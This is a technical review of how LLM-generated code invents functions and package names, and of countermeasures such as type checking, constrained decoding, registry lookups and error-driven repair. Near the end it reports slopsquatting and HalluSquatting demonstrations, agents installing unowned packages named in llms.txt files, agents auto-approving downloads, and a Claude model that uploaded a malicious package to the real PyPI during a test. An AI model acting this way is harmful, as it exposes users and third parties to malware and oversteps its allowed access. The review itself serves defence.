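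They tested it on 51 code updates from each of two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Codestral 22B. It raised no false alarms and found 73% of Qwen's hallucinations and 90% of Codestral's. GPT-5-mini, judging the same code, found 67% and 56%, and between a third and a half of its alarms were wrong or gave the wrong reason. A Java compiler would also reject these hallucinations, but it usually needs the whole project, while the tool can check a fragment.

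Java can catch such errors reliably because programmers have to declare the type of each function's inputs. Python has no such requirement:

```python
def without_gaps(users):
    return users.remove_nulls()
```

Nothing here shows what `users` is. Python accepts any object that has a `remove_nulls` function when the line runs, so a checker has no reason to report an error. Mypy, a widely used Python checker, by default skips the body of any function without type annotations, so it would miss both inventions in the password example. Pyright, another checker, tries to infer the missing types.

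Type inference also has limits. Miranda-Pena and colleagues point out that the same pandas operation can return a different type depending on whether the data have one column or two. Stubs can also be too vague. In one of their examples, a model passed a list of pairs to a NumPy function that accepts only a one-dimensional list, and the checkers missed the error because the stubs did not specify the number of dimensions.

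### What the checkers caught

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested Mypy, Pyright and a set of rules extracted from library documentation on code from six older models: Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the small open models Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B. The tasks came from three Python benchmarks. DS-1000 has 1,000 data-science problems that use seven libraries, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 problems that use 139. ODEX covers 79 libraries, and the researchers excluded its questions that need no library.

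They ran each program and counted a hallucination if the program stopped because of a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute or a `TypeError`. The table shows the share of these hallucinations that each tool flagged, from the model with the lowest share to the one with the highest. For comparison, it includes OpenAI's o3-mini, which predicted whether the code would run.

| Tool | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
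|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Extracted rules | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

The paper's main reported range, 14% to 85%, covers only Pyright's results. Mypy may have done so badly on BigCodeBench because the tasks ask for complete functions, which models often write without type annotations. The extracted rules apply only where code uses a library's name or its usual abbreviation. For example, they missed the invented parameter `punctuation_pattern` in a call to `CountVectorizer` because the program had imported `CountVectorizer` directly and called it without the library's name.

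Pyright also raised many false alarms. Half of the GPT-4 programs it flagged on DS-1000, and about two-thirds of those it flagged on BigCodeBench, contained no error of any kind.

Even a correctly flagged program does not show that the checker found the invention, because the warning may concern something else. The researchers therefore examined 200 hallucinations from each benchmark by hand. They also judged whether a better checker could have caught each one:

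| | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mypy or Pyright raised a warning | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| The warning had the right reason | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| A better checker could catch it | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The last row is an estimate of the ceiling for this kind of tool. The large gap between it and the row above comes mostly from checkers failing to track types as values pass through a program. The ceiling depends on judgement, but two annotators agreed on it fairly well (Cohen's kappa 0.72).

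In many of the cases beyond the ceiling, everything the code refers to exists. In one type of BigCodeBench failure, the request mentions a "dataset", the model writes code for a pandas table, and the test supplies a NumPy array. The program stops with an error that counts as a hallucination. Ambiguous requests like this caused about 37% of the sampled cases in ODEX and 34% in BigCodeBench, but only 1% in DS-1000, whose requests are longer.

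### Shares of responses and shares of failures

The paper's abstract gives hallucination rates of 8.1% to 40% as a share of responses, which appears to be the wrong denominator. In the results, 8.1% is the share of GPT-4's errors on DS-1000 that were hallucinations before any repair, and the other rates before repair go up to 44.9%.

The BigCodeBench results support this reading. Gemma 2 2B's programs failed to run 49.4% of the time. If hallucinations caused 44.9% of those failures, they affected 22.2% of all responses, which matches the figure the paper gives elsewhere for this model. The calculation also matches the paper's figures for the other two open models on BigCodeBench, though the tables agree less well on the other benchmarks. The same calculation puts GPT-4's rate on BigCodeBench at about 7.5% of responses instead of 36.6%. The paper reports rates per response only for the three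 small open models, and these rates range from 5.4% to 22.2%.

The same problem affects the repair results. Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked o3-mini to fix the programs that had failed, either with no report or with one from Mypy or Pyright. The table shows the BigCodeBench results for o3-mini without a report. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

| | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | Gemma 2 2B before | Gemma 2 2B after |
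|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that run | 79.6% | 82.6% | 50.6% | 77.5% |
| Programs that pass the tests | 46.0% | 47.2% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Hallucinations among failures | 36.6% | 35.4% | 44.9% | 42.7% |
| Hallucinations among all responses | 7.5% | 6.2% | 22.2% | 9.6% |

The researchers conclude that repair makes more programs run but leaves the hallucination rate unchanged. The rate in the third row is unchanged, but the number of failures fell, so the number of hallucinations fell too. According to the last row, repair removed more than half of Gemma's hallucinations and fewer than a fifth of GPT-4's. Repair worked better on DS-1000, where it cut hallucinations from 8.1% to 1.9% of GPT-4's failures.

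The checkers' reports added little. On DS-1000 and BigCodeBench, o3-mini got more programs to run without the reports than with them. With Pyright's report, for example, only 61.7% of Gemma's BigCodeBench programs ran.

### Correcting names from the syntax tree

A program can also correct invented names without using a model. The tool in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) converts the code into a syntax tree, which shows the functions it calls and their arguments. It then compares each call with a list of the library's real functions, replaces an unknown name with the most similarly spelled real one, and adds missing imports.

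The tool builds its list by importing each library and recording what it contains, so the list matches the installed version. But importing a library runs its code, which makes the method safe only for libraries the developer already trusts.

On 200 short Python programs, the tool found 141 of 161 errors (87.6%) and corrected 124 (77%). It raised no false alarms on the 39 correct programs, but 39 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. The whole run took under 0.2 seconds.

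The test was also easier than real use. GPT-5 wrote the programs to contain particular errors, and 110 of the 161 were misspellings such as `pd.read_exel`. Another 48 were missing imports, which are ordinary bugs because the function exists. Replacing a name with a similar one would not fix `remove_nulls`, because the correct name, `dropna`, looks nothing like it.

A similar name can also be the wrong one. The tool changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` in a program that needed `np.mean`, the function for averages. Such a correction can be worse than none, because it removes the error message that would have alerted the developer.

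### Blocking tokens during generation

Constrained decoding prevents an invalid name instead of correcting it. Suppose a model has written `users.` and considers only three tokens for what comes next. The software then does the following:

1. It takes the model's probability for each token.
2. It checks whether any permitted name could begin with the text so far plus that token.
3. It masks the tokens that fail this check by setting their probabilities to zero.
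4. It renormalises the rest, dividing each by their total so that they again add up to 1.
5. It picks a token from the new probabilities, appends it and repeats the process.

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted pandas function | After masking | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `remove` | 0.60 | none | 0 | 0 |
| `drop` | 0.30 | `dropna` | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| `fill` | 0.10 | `fillna` | 0.10 | 0.25 |

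The mask makes `remove_nulls` impossible, and if the software draws tokens at random, the model is three times as likely to begin `dropna` as `fillna`. But `fillna` is wrong here because it keeps the incomplete rows and fills the gaps with a substitute value. The mask guarantees only that the name exists, so in a quarter of cases it would turn an invented name that stops the program into a bug that may go unnoticed.

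Constrained generation requires the model's probabilities at every step, which anyone can get from an open-weight model running on their own computer. Commercial services generally return only the chosen tokens, so the provider would have to build in the constraint. Some providers already do this for JSON, a standard format for structured data.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues used their extracted rules in this way with the three open models. The table shows hallucinations as a share of all responses, without and with the constraint:

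| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B | Granite 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 10.4% → 12.6% | 10.4% → 6.7% | 6.7% → 6.6% |
| ODEX | 5.4% → 4.8% | 8.9% → 8.2% | 6.0% → 4.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 22.2% → 18.1% | 18.4% → 21.2% | 7.6% → 8.2% |

The rate fell in six of the nine comparisons and rose in three. The share of programs that passed their tests fell in six comparisons, including all three for Qwen3 8B, the strongest of these models. The average response took 34.8 seconds instead of 22.3.

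Hallucinations remained partly because the rules cannot track variables. They can check `pd.read_csv`, but they cannot determine that `users` is a pandas table, so they don't block `users.remove_nulls`. In other cases the constraint prevented the hallucination but the code was still wrong. When asked for a horizontal stem plot, the model used a nonexistent parameter without the constraint, and with it used only real parameters, none of which made the plot horizontal.

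### Using types as the constraint

A constraint that tracks types can cover calls on variables. Mündler, He and colleagues built one for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025). Their software checks whether an unfinished program can still be completed without a type error. An ordinary type checker can't do this because it expects a finished program.

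In one example, the variable `num` holds a number and the program so far ends in `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` requires text, so closing the call there is a type error, but CodeLlama 34B did this when it ran without constraints. The constraint software searches for operations that convert a number to text, finds `.toString()`, and permits tokens that begin it. The model then wrote `parseInt(num.toString())`.

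Checking every token in the vocabulary at every step was so slow that all the test problems exceeded a five-minute limit. Mündler and colleagues therefore let the model draw a token first, then check only that token. If it is invalid, they set its probability to zero and draw again. With Gemma 2 2B, the first token drawn at each step was valid 99.4% of the time.

They tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote new programs, the constraint reduced the number that failed to compile by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. A perfect constraint on syntax alone would have reduced it by only 9% and 5%, because most of the failures were type errors. Type errors include invented functions, but the paper gives no separate count of those.

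The number of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5%. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, the pass rate rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. When the task was to repair a program that did not compile, the average gain was 37%. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

Some of the remaining failures came from models that could not recover after the software blocked a token. For example, CodeLlama started to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such function. The software steered it to `.toString` instead, and it kept adding calls to the same line until it reached the length limit.

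### When the rules reject valid code

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same TypeScript software on the same six models and reached the opposite conclusion. In all 24 of their comparisons across models, benchmarks and temperatures, more programs passed their tests without the constraint, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

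The disagreement comes largely from how the two groups applied the constraint. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program from the start. Mündler and colleagues first generated programs without it and regenerated only those that failed to compile, because the software does not support all of TypeScript. The constraint therefore could not spoil a program that already compiled. The failed programs also got a second attempt, which the unconstrained models did not get, so some of the gain may be due to the retry.

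The unsupported features matter because models use them often. Biagiola and colleagues collected 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without the constraint and that compiled. The constraint software would have rejected 982 of them.

One of these programs counts palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Without the constraint, the model calls a function named `isPalindrome` and defines it further down, which TypeScript allows. The constraint software accepts only functions that the program has already defined, so it blocked the rest of the name after the model had written `is`. The model then completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The program compiled but gave the wrong answer. In other runs, the same substitution led the model to repeat itself until it ran out of time.

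To measure the effect of missing rules more directly, the researchers turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files. Its grammar is small enough to implement completely. They then removed one harmless option, the space before an equals sign. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference file:

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
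| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a great deal but did not help the largest, because the largest made almost no syntax errors. When the grammar lacked the option to write a space, the largest model was affected most, usually by running out of time. Apparently, a model performs poorly when it assigns a high probability to a space but cannot write one.

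Further training can adapt a model to an incomplete constraint. After Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 32B for programs that TypeScript accepts, its pass rate on HumanEval under the constraint rose from 72.3% to 77.6%. The retrained model scored 82.0% without the constraint. A safer approach is to let the model write freely, compile the result and use the constraint only if compilation fails, as Mündler and colleagues did.

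Python libraries would make a complete rule especially hard to write. For example, pandas lets a program read a table's "password" column as `users.password`. A constraint based only on the library's own functions would block this valid code, because the column names come from the data.

### Restricting package names to a list

Package names are easier to constrain because the registry provides a complete list. *PackMonitor* uses 706,618 names from PyPI to restrict what a model can write after `pip install`. It monitors the output for this command and does not restrict other text. Once the command appears, it permits only tokens that could continue a listed name, and the model can end the name only when it is complete.

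The paper gives the example of `google-protobuf`, a nonexistent package that models recommend for Google's Protocol Buffers. The mistake is understandable because Python programs import the real package, named `protobuf` on PyPI, as `google.protobuf`.

Checking hundreds of thousands of names at every step would be slow, so the software first compiles them into an automaton, a map of which characters can follow which. Building the map takes about 4.4 seconds for a list this size, but loading a saved copy takes less than 0.1 seconds.

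The researchers tested five open models from 2023 and 2024, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They used a testing tool that keeps generating new requests designed to trigger invented packages. Between 1.8% and 11.6% of responses contained an invented package without the constraint, and none did with it. The constraint increased the average response time by 7% to 28%, or 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. The paper's summary gives a maximum increase of 0.3 seconds, which excludes the result for CodeLlama.

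The zero follows from the design, since the same list determines what the model can write and what counts as real. The models' HumanEval scores did not change, but HumanEval is a weak test of side effects because its short problems rarely call for an install command.

The researchers did not measure whether the packages that replaced the invented ones suited the task. If a model begins to write `securehashlib`, the constraint may lead it to another package whose name starts with the same letters. That package could be unrelated to the task, or an attacker could have registered it. As with adaptive unlearning, a malicious package already registered as `securehashlib` would count as real.

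The current version also misses invented packages in `import` lines, requirements files and JavaScript install commands. The published rule for install commands allows only a series of names, without version numbers as in `pandas==2.2`. If the software follows that rule literally, it would block a valid and common command, much as the TypeScript software blocked `isPalindrome`. The saved list also needs regular updates, whereas a lookup after generation can use the live registry.

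## Checking package names against a registry

A registry lookup works with any model because it needs only the finished text. It has to come before installation, since installing a package can run code that its publisher wrote. The lookup is simple, but working out which names to look up is difficult, and a package that exists can still be the wrong one.

### From generated text to a decision

Suppose a model replies to a request with an install command and a Python program. A checker can process the reply as follows:

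1. It extracts package names from the install command and module names from the import lines.
2. It drops modules that belong to Python's standard library.
3. It converts the remaining module names to package names, so that `import yaml` leads to PyYAML. Names from the install command stay as they are, because `pip` fetches whatever has exactly that name.
4. It normalises each name. PyPI ignores capital letters and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same character, so `Scikit_Learn` and `scikit-learn` are one package.
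5. It asks the registry about each name. The server normally returns the code 200 if the package exists and 404 if it does not.
6. It allows the installation, blocks it or refers it to a person.

The server may also be overloaded and return neither code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) treats this as no evidence either way and puts the chance that the name is invented at 50%. A cautious checker would pause the installation and query the registry again.

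Extracting package names from text can cause more errors than looking them up in a registry. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a checker for open models that developers can run themselves. Their first version searched the whole reply, so it flagged English words such as "github" and abbreviations such as `np`. When a user typed "Install requests, flask and pandas.", the tool treated "and" as a package name.

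With that version, the main model's answers to 79% of requests still contained flagged names after retries. The figure fell to 57% when the checker read only code, and to about 30% after the researchers added a table of 24 import names and repaired a software mismatch. The sets of requests overlapped but were not identical. Even so, the checker evidently caused much of the original failure rate.

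An extractor can also miss package names. Churilov's takes only the first package from each `pip install` command and skips requirements files. This causes some undercounting in a measurement, but a security tool with the same rule would let any package after the first through unchecked.

### False alarms and misses

A checker that blocks every missing name and allows every existing one makes both kinds of error:

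| What the code names | On PyPI? | Simple check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented package `securehashlib` | no | block | correct |
| The module `yaml`, from the real package PyYAML | no | block | false alarm |
| A company's private package | no | block | false alarm |
| `tabula`, when the program needs `tabula-py` | yes | allow | miss |
| An invented name that an attacker has registered | yes | allow | miss |

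On ordinary tasks, a simple check may produce only false alarms. Hillah and colleagues had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, write 1,134 programs for BigCodeBench tasks. Only two of the imported names were missing from PyPI, and both were correct module names for the packages `python-dateutil` and `opencv-python`. With a list of 15 such names, the checker found no invented imports.

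Churilov's rates of 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions look very different, but the requests also differ. Hillah and colleagues describe the BigCodeBench tasks as requests to do a job with a particular mainstream library, which makes a model less likely to invent one.

For private packages, the checker also has to search the company's own registry, and the installer has to fetch them from there. An outsider can publish a package on PyPI under the same name as a private one, and a badly configured installer may fetch the public version, which security researchers call dependency confusion. A checker that tests only whether a name exists in some registry would approve the installation. It would also wrongly accept some Python package names that models invent if it looked them up on npm, where real packages have those names.

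Fixing the false alarms can make the checker miss real errors. If it replaced every module name with the matching package name, even in install commands, it would approve `pip install yaml` because PyYAML exists, but `pip` would fetch whatever someone had registered as `yaml`. Raj and Sahu avoid this by consulting their table only after a lookup has failed.

But their rule brings back some false alarms. Python programs import the image library Pillow as `PIL`, and PyPI also lists a package called `pil`. The lookup therefore succeeds, so the checker never consults the table and evaluates the wrong package. Churilov avoids both problems by recording whether each name came from an import line or an install command.

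### How slopsquatting defeats the lookup

In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that a model has invented. A registry check that would have blocked the name then returns the same answer as for any legitimate package. Anyone with an email address can register a name, and Churilov notes that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the victim's computer.

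Churilov measured how often people register such names, and an accident allowed him to test whether publishing the names makes registration more likely. In April 2026 he sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket a report of the names that all five of his models had invented. A day later he put the list in a public repository by mistake, and it stayed public until November. He never published the vast majority of the other invented names.

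By 7 November, 25 of the 2,282 invented names had become real packages. These were one of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). For the main comparison, Churilov matched published names with unpublished ones of similar length and frequency that four of the five models had invented. In this comparison, none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones had become real packages.

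Churilov therefore found no effect of publication, but the experiment could have missed a fairly large one. With groups of this size, it had a good chance of detecting an increase only if publication raised the share from 1% to about 10.5%. The 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but a doubling from 1% to 2% would fit the data. Churilov also knows of few people who read the list. People downloaded the archived copy 20 times, and one person made a public copy of the repository.

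Registering a package name does not show malicious intent, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. Of the 25 packages, one had contained malware, which npm has since removed. Another was empty and described by its publisher as a reservation, and a third contained only a description file. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Malicious registrations could also mislead adaptive unlearning, but only one of these 25 is known to have been malicious.

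The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the tests. npm had replaced 13 of these packages with harmless placeholders, which stop anyone else from claiming the names, so a simple lookup would show that the packages exist. The other ten had been on PyPI but were no longer there.

Some packages recorded as malware come from researchers seeking rewards for finding security flaws, rather than from criminals. According to OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, these researchers accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to a major public database between October 2024 and January 2025.

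### Demonstrations and real attacks

Most of the well-known cases are demonstrations. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early one by the researcher Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models kept recommending a package called `huggingface-cli`. The real command-line tool comes with `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name in January 2024, and it had 30,000 downloads within three months.

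An invented package name can spread without further help from a model, as `react-codeshift` did. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to 47 skill files, which contain instructions for coding agents on how to do particular jobs. A language model had written the files, and someone added them to a public repository in October 2025, apparently without review. The name seems to combine those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. At least two of the files included instructions to run it with `npx`, a command that can download and start an npm package in one step.

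Other developers copied the files, and 237 repositories referred to the package by 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name himself. His package was empty, and nobody was harmed. It had about 74 downloads on the first day and one to four on each of the next five days. He attributes the later downloads to agents, because unused packages normally get none after mirrors and security scanners have first downloaded them. This is plausible but unproven, since download counts do not identify who or what downloaded the package.

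HalluSquatting, from July 2026, was also a demonstration, although the headline of the OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* (2026) could suggest an outbreak. Researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit studied invented names for code repositories and agent skills. In the worst cases, models invented names in 85% of attempts to copy a repository and 100% of attempts to install a skill. The researchers got real coding tools to run their commands and argued that criminals could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, in the same way. A lookup on PyPI or npm would not help here, because the names of repositories and skills are registered elsewhere.

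Another experiment, in August 2026, reached real companies. It concerned llms.txt files, a proposed way for websites to give information to language models and agents (Common Crawl, *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*, 2026). Researchers scanned 6,214 domains of defence contractors and large companies and found that these files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody owned on 120 sites (Ars Technica, *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks*, 2026).

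The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that reported back when they ran. Machines at a few dozen companies ran the code, including some in the Fortune 500. The reports showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes had been involved in installations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* names the researchers' company as Pandex and reports that the first installation came after four minutes. It also gives the number of files as 8,565 instead of 8,265.

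Hallucination was only part of the cause. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages and copying mistakes along with invented documentation. The agents were following a company's own instructions. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) repeats what Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, told a reporter: "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them". The danger is probably concentrated in a few files, since Ahrefs found that 97% of the llms.txt files on sites using its web analytics had no visitors in May 2026.

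The same investigation turned up an apparent attack. Ars Technica and Tom's Hardware both report that at least one file led to real malware, and 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, connects it with Clerk, which provides login software. *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of malicious packages, describes a package with a Clerk-related name, probably the same one. When installed, the package sent the user's name, the computer's name and the current folder to an outside server, which is reconnaissance. The entry does not identify the publisher or any damage.

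Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes another real incident, which a Claude model caused during a security test by Anthropic. A document in the test environment told developers to install a Python package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious package, opened an account on the real PyPI and uploaded the package under that name. It was available for about an hour, and 15 legitimate systems downloaded it, including a security company's automatic scanner.

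### Judging a package by its metadata

Because an attacker's package exists, a detector has to look at other evidence, such as its age, its publisher and its number of releases. Hillah and colleagues turn such evidence into a probability. They treat a package as recent if it appeared within the past 180 days, and then apply three rules:

| Evidence | Starting probability that the package is a problem |
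|---|---|
| Recent, with only one release | 40% |
| Recent, with no author named | 30% |
| Recent, with a description of one word or none | 25% |

If several rules apply, the detector uses the highest probability, because the rules overlap too much to count as separate evidence. A name missing from PyPI starts at 98%. The starting values for the three rules are the researchers' own judgements, so they are designed to give way quickly to experience. For the rule about missing authors, the probability after people have reviewed some alarms is

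```
(3 + alarms that were right) / (10 + all alarms reviewed)
```

which is 30% at the start and falls to 10% after 20 false alarms in a row.

To provoke errors, the researchers also gave each of the six models 100 requests for obscure or invented libraries. In the resulting 600 programs, the metadata rules raised ten alarms beyond those from the lookup, each with a probability of about 30%. All ten were for the same two packages, which were less than six months old and had no named author. A company that blocks installations only above 50% would let both packages through unless it also sent anything above 20% to a reviewer.

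Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either package is malicious, and the models did not invent them, since the requests had named both. The test shows that metadata can help flag a package that a registry lookup would accept, but not how often this would catch an attack.

In August 2026, Raj and Sahu described a checker that looks up each name and then passes existing packages to a classifier, which uses eight features of the name and two of the package's metadata. They tested it on answers to 300 requests, many of them written to provoke invented package names. Llama 3.1 8B answered the requests, with Llama 3.3 70B used where it failed. The checker raised 179 alarms, 90 of them for names already on PyPI. The paper describes these packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes that a lookup alone would have missed.

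The paper's list of names does not support this reading. By a count from that list, 54 of the 90 alarms were for names under which Python imports well-known packages, including 36 for `pil`. It is correct to import Pillow as `PIL` but a mistake to install it under that name, and the paper does not separate the two cases. The remaining 36 alarms, for other names, could include real squats, though the researchers did not check every package. It is accurate to say that half were already registered, but this does not mean that half were traps.

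A simple rule that flags any package with no listed maintainer or no link to GitHub did as well as the classifier in tests with two to twelve invented names per model. Raj and Sahu warn that PyPI's public data often omits maintainers, so small legitimate projects may look suspicious. They also did not test whether an attacker could fool the classifier by adding a GitHub link.

False alarms matter more when software acts on them automatically. In this system, an alarm makes the model retry at a higher temperature. Retrying cleared 28 of 114 flagged answers, and the larger Llama model cleared 14 of the 85 it then received. Raj and Sahu attribute the low second figure to the two models' shared training, which they say leads both to invent the same names. But if the checker flags a correct import of Pillow, a model can clear the alarm only by avoiding the library.

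Download counts are an even weaker sign of safety. Lanyado's empty package had 30,000 downloads because models kept recommending it. Another package, which OpenSourceMalware cites as an example of an exploited invented name, was still on npm after 168,000 downloads, despite reports to the registry. Requiring a minimum number of downloads would reject most new squats but approve the most downloaded ones.

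### Rules for installation

Companies can also restrict installation without trying to judge each package. The main options protect against different things:

| Rule | New squat | Old squat | Wrong but harmless package | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup only | allows | allows | allows | false alarms |
| Approved list | blocks | blocks | blocks, unless listed | someone has to review additions |
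| Waiting period | blocks | allows | allows, if old enough | delays new packages and fixes |
| Registry's name ban | prevents, if the name is banned | prevents, if banned in time | no effect | covers only known names |

An approved list gives the most protection if the reviewers choose well. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* reports similar advice from Lanyado's research, that developers should download only from vetted libraries. Reviewing may be manageable in established projects, where Twist and Zhang found that coding agents rarely add new packages. A new project, or one in a fast-moving field, would need approvals far more often.

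A waiting period requires no judgement about individual packages. Even a one-day wait would have stopped the package that Claude uploaded, which was online for about an hour. The rule works only if someone else finds and removes the malicious package during the wait. It can also delay an urgent security fix, unless the company makes exceptions. The wait should apply to each new version as well as each new package, because attackers sometimes take over an established project and publish a malicious update.

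Registries can protect people who have no checker. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm reserves some groups of names for particular organisations. When Churilov sent PyPI his earlier list of more than 100 Python names, PyPI's security team replied that 41 could still be registered. Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names.

A registry can't realistically ban every package name a model might invent, since most invented names come from only one model. But the few names invented by all five models Churilov tested come up so often that banning a short list of them could cover a large share of the risk. The drawback is that developers with a legitimate use for a banned name couldn't use it either.

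Whichever rule a company chooses, the installer or a company-run copy of the registry should enforce it, not the agent. When `npx` cannot find a package on the computer, it asks permission to download it, and Eriksen observes that agents simply agree, as most people do. Enforcing the rule in the installer or registry also covers each package's dependencies. Hillah and colleagues point out that a checker that reads only the generated code misses these, so it would approve a trustworthy package that depends on a compromised one.

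## Running the code and its tests

Once its packages are installed, a program can run, and Python looks up the names on each line it reaches. Coding agents run the program repeatedly, using error messages to revise it until it passes its tests. This catches most invented functions that the tests reach, but a program can still pass its tests while relying on something false.

### An invented function in the loop

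*GitChameleon* (2024), the predecessor of the benchmark by Misra and colleagues, gives a short example of such a loop. The task was to use the machine-learning library PyTorch to compute the natural logarithm of the absolute value of the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

1. Codestral 22B wrote a program that called `torch.special.gamma`, which does not exist.
2. Python stopped at that line with an `AttributeError`. The message suggested `digamma`, a real function that computes something else.
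3. The researchers gave the model the error message.
4. The model ignored the suggestion and rewrote the program with `torch.lgamma`, a real function that computes exactly what the task asked for.

The new version has no invented names, but the model also took the absolute value of the result. In simplified form:

```python
x = torch.linspace(0, 10, steps=10)            # ten numbers from 0 to 10
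torch.log(torch.abs(torch.special.gamma(x)))   # first version: AttributeError
torch.abs(torch.lgamma(x))                     # second version: runs
torch.lgamma(x)                                # correct
```

The logarithm is negative for inputs between 1 and 2. For 1.11, one of the ten inputs, the right answer is about −0.054, but the second version gives 0.054. The revision therefore replaced a hallucination that stopped the program with a bug that makes one of the ten results wrong, and only a test that checks that result would reveal it.

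Error messages can also point to the wrong repair. In an example from Erfanian and colleagues, a model wrote `from Pillow import Image`, and Python reported no module named `Pillow`. Installing Pillow would not help, because its import name is `PIL`. In another example, the model called `endpoint` where the code needed `route`, and Python raised an error about the parameter `defaults`. Deleting the parameter would remove the error but leave the call to the wrong function.

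### Why Willison considers these errors the least dangerous

The programmer Simon Willison argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025) that developers worry too much about invented functions. An invented function causes an error as soon as the code runs, and the developer can fix it or give the error message to the model. Many coding agents do this automatically. Willison describes running the code as "a powerful form of fact checking for free." A false statement in ordinary prose has no such test, so a reader has to be sceptical and check it.

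Willison uses "hallucination" only for references to things that do not exist. He considers mistakes that cause no error when the code runs, such as the wrong sign in the gamma example, more dangerous. He does not claim that a successful run shows that code is correct. He advises developers to try the program by hand, because neither code review nor automated tests can prove that it does the right thing.

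The argument assumes that an invented name causes an error and that the error leads to a repair. Both assumptions are often true, but not always.

### How often an error message leads to a repair

McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, measured how often very small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, could repair their own or each other's programs after seeing the error. The table shows the share of failures they repaired, with ranges covering different combinations of models:

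| Error | What it usually means | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| `NameError` | the program uses a name that it never defined or imported | 50–67% | 25–55% |
| `TypeError` | a call has the wrong kind or number of inputs | 33–67% | 22–67% |
| `AssertionError` | the program ran but gave a wrong answer | 4–24% | 7–35% |

A `NameError` identifies the missing name, while a failed test may show only that the program returned 3 instead of 5. These results support Willison's view that invented names are easier to repair than logic errors. But on two HumanEval problems, every model kept using the same invented name even though the error message identified it.

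The loop raised the share of HumanEval problems that Llama 3.2 3B solved from 46.7% to 57.3%, and the share that a coding model of the same size solved from 81.5% to 85.1%. These results may overstate the gains because the models got feedback from the same tests that determined their scores. The loop has to stop once the tests pass. When McAndrews made the models keep revising, they broke between 14% and 62% of the programs that had worked at first.

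Misra and colleagues avoided the scoring problem by using separate tests. If a program failed, the model saw the error from a short visible test and tried again, and hidden tests determined the score. The table shows success rates before and after this feedback:

| Model | Visible test before | Visible test after | Hidden tests before | Hidden tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 76.8% | 48.5% | 63.4% |
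| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8% | 75.9% | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.0% | 73.8% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35.1% | 74.4% | 33.8% | 67.7% |

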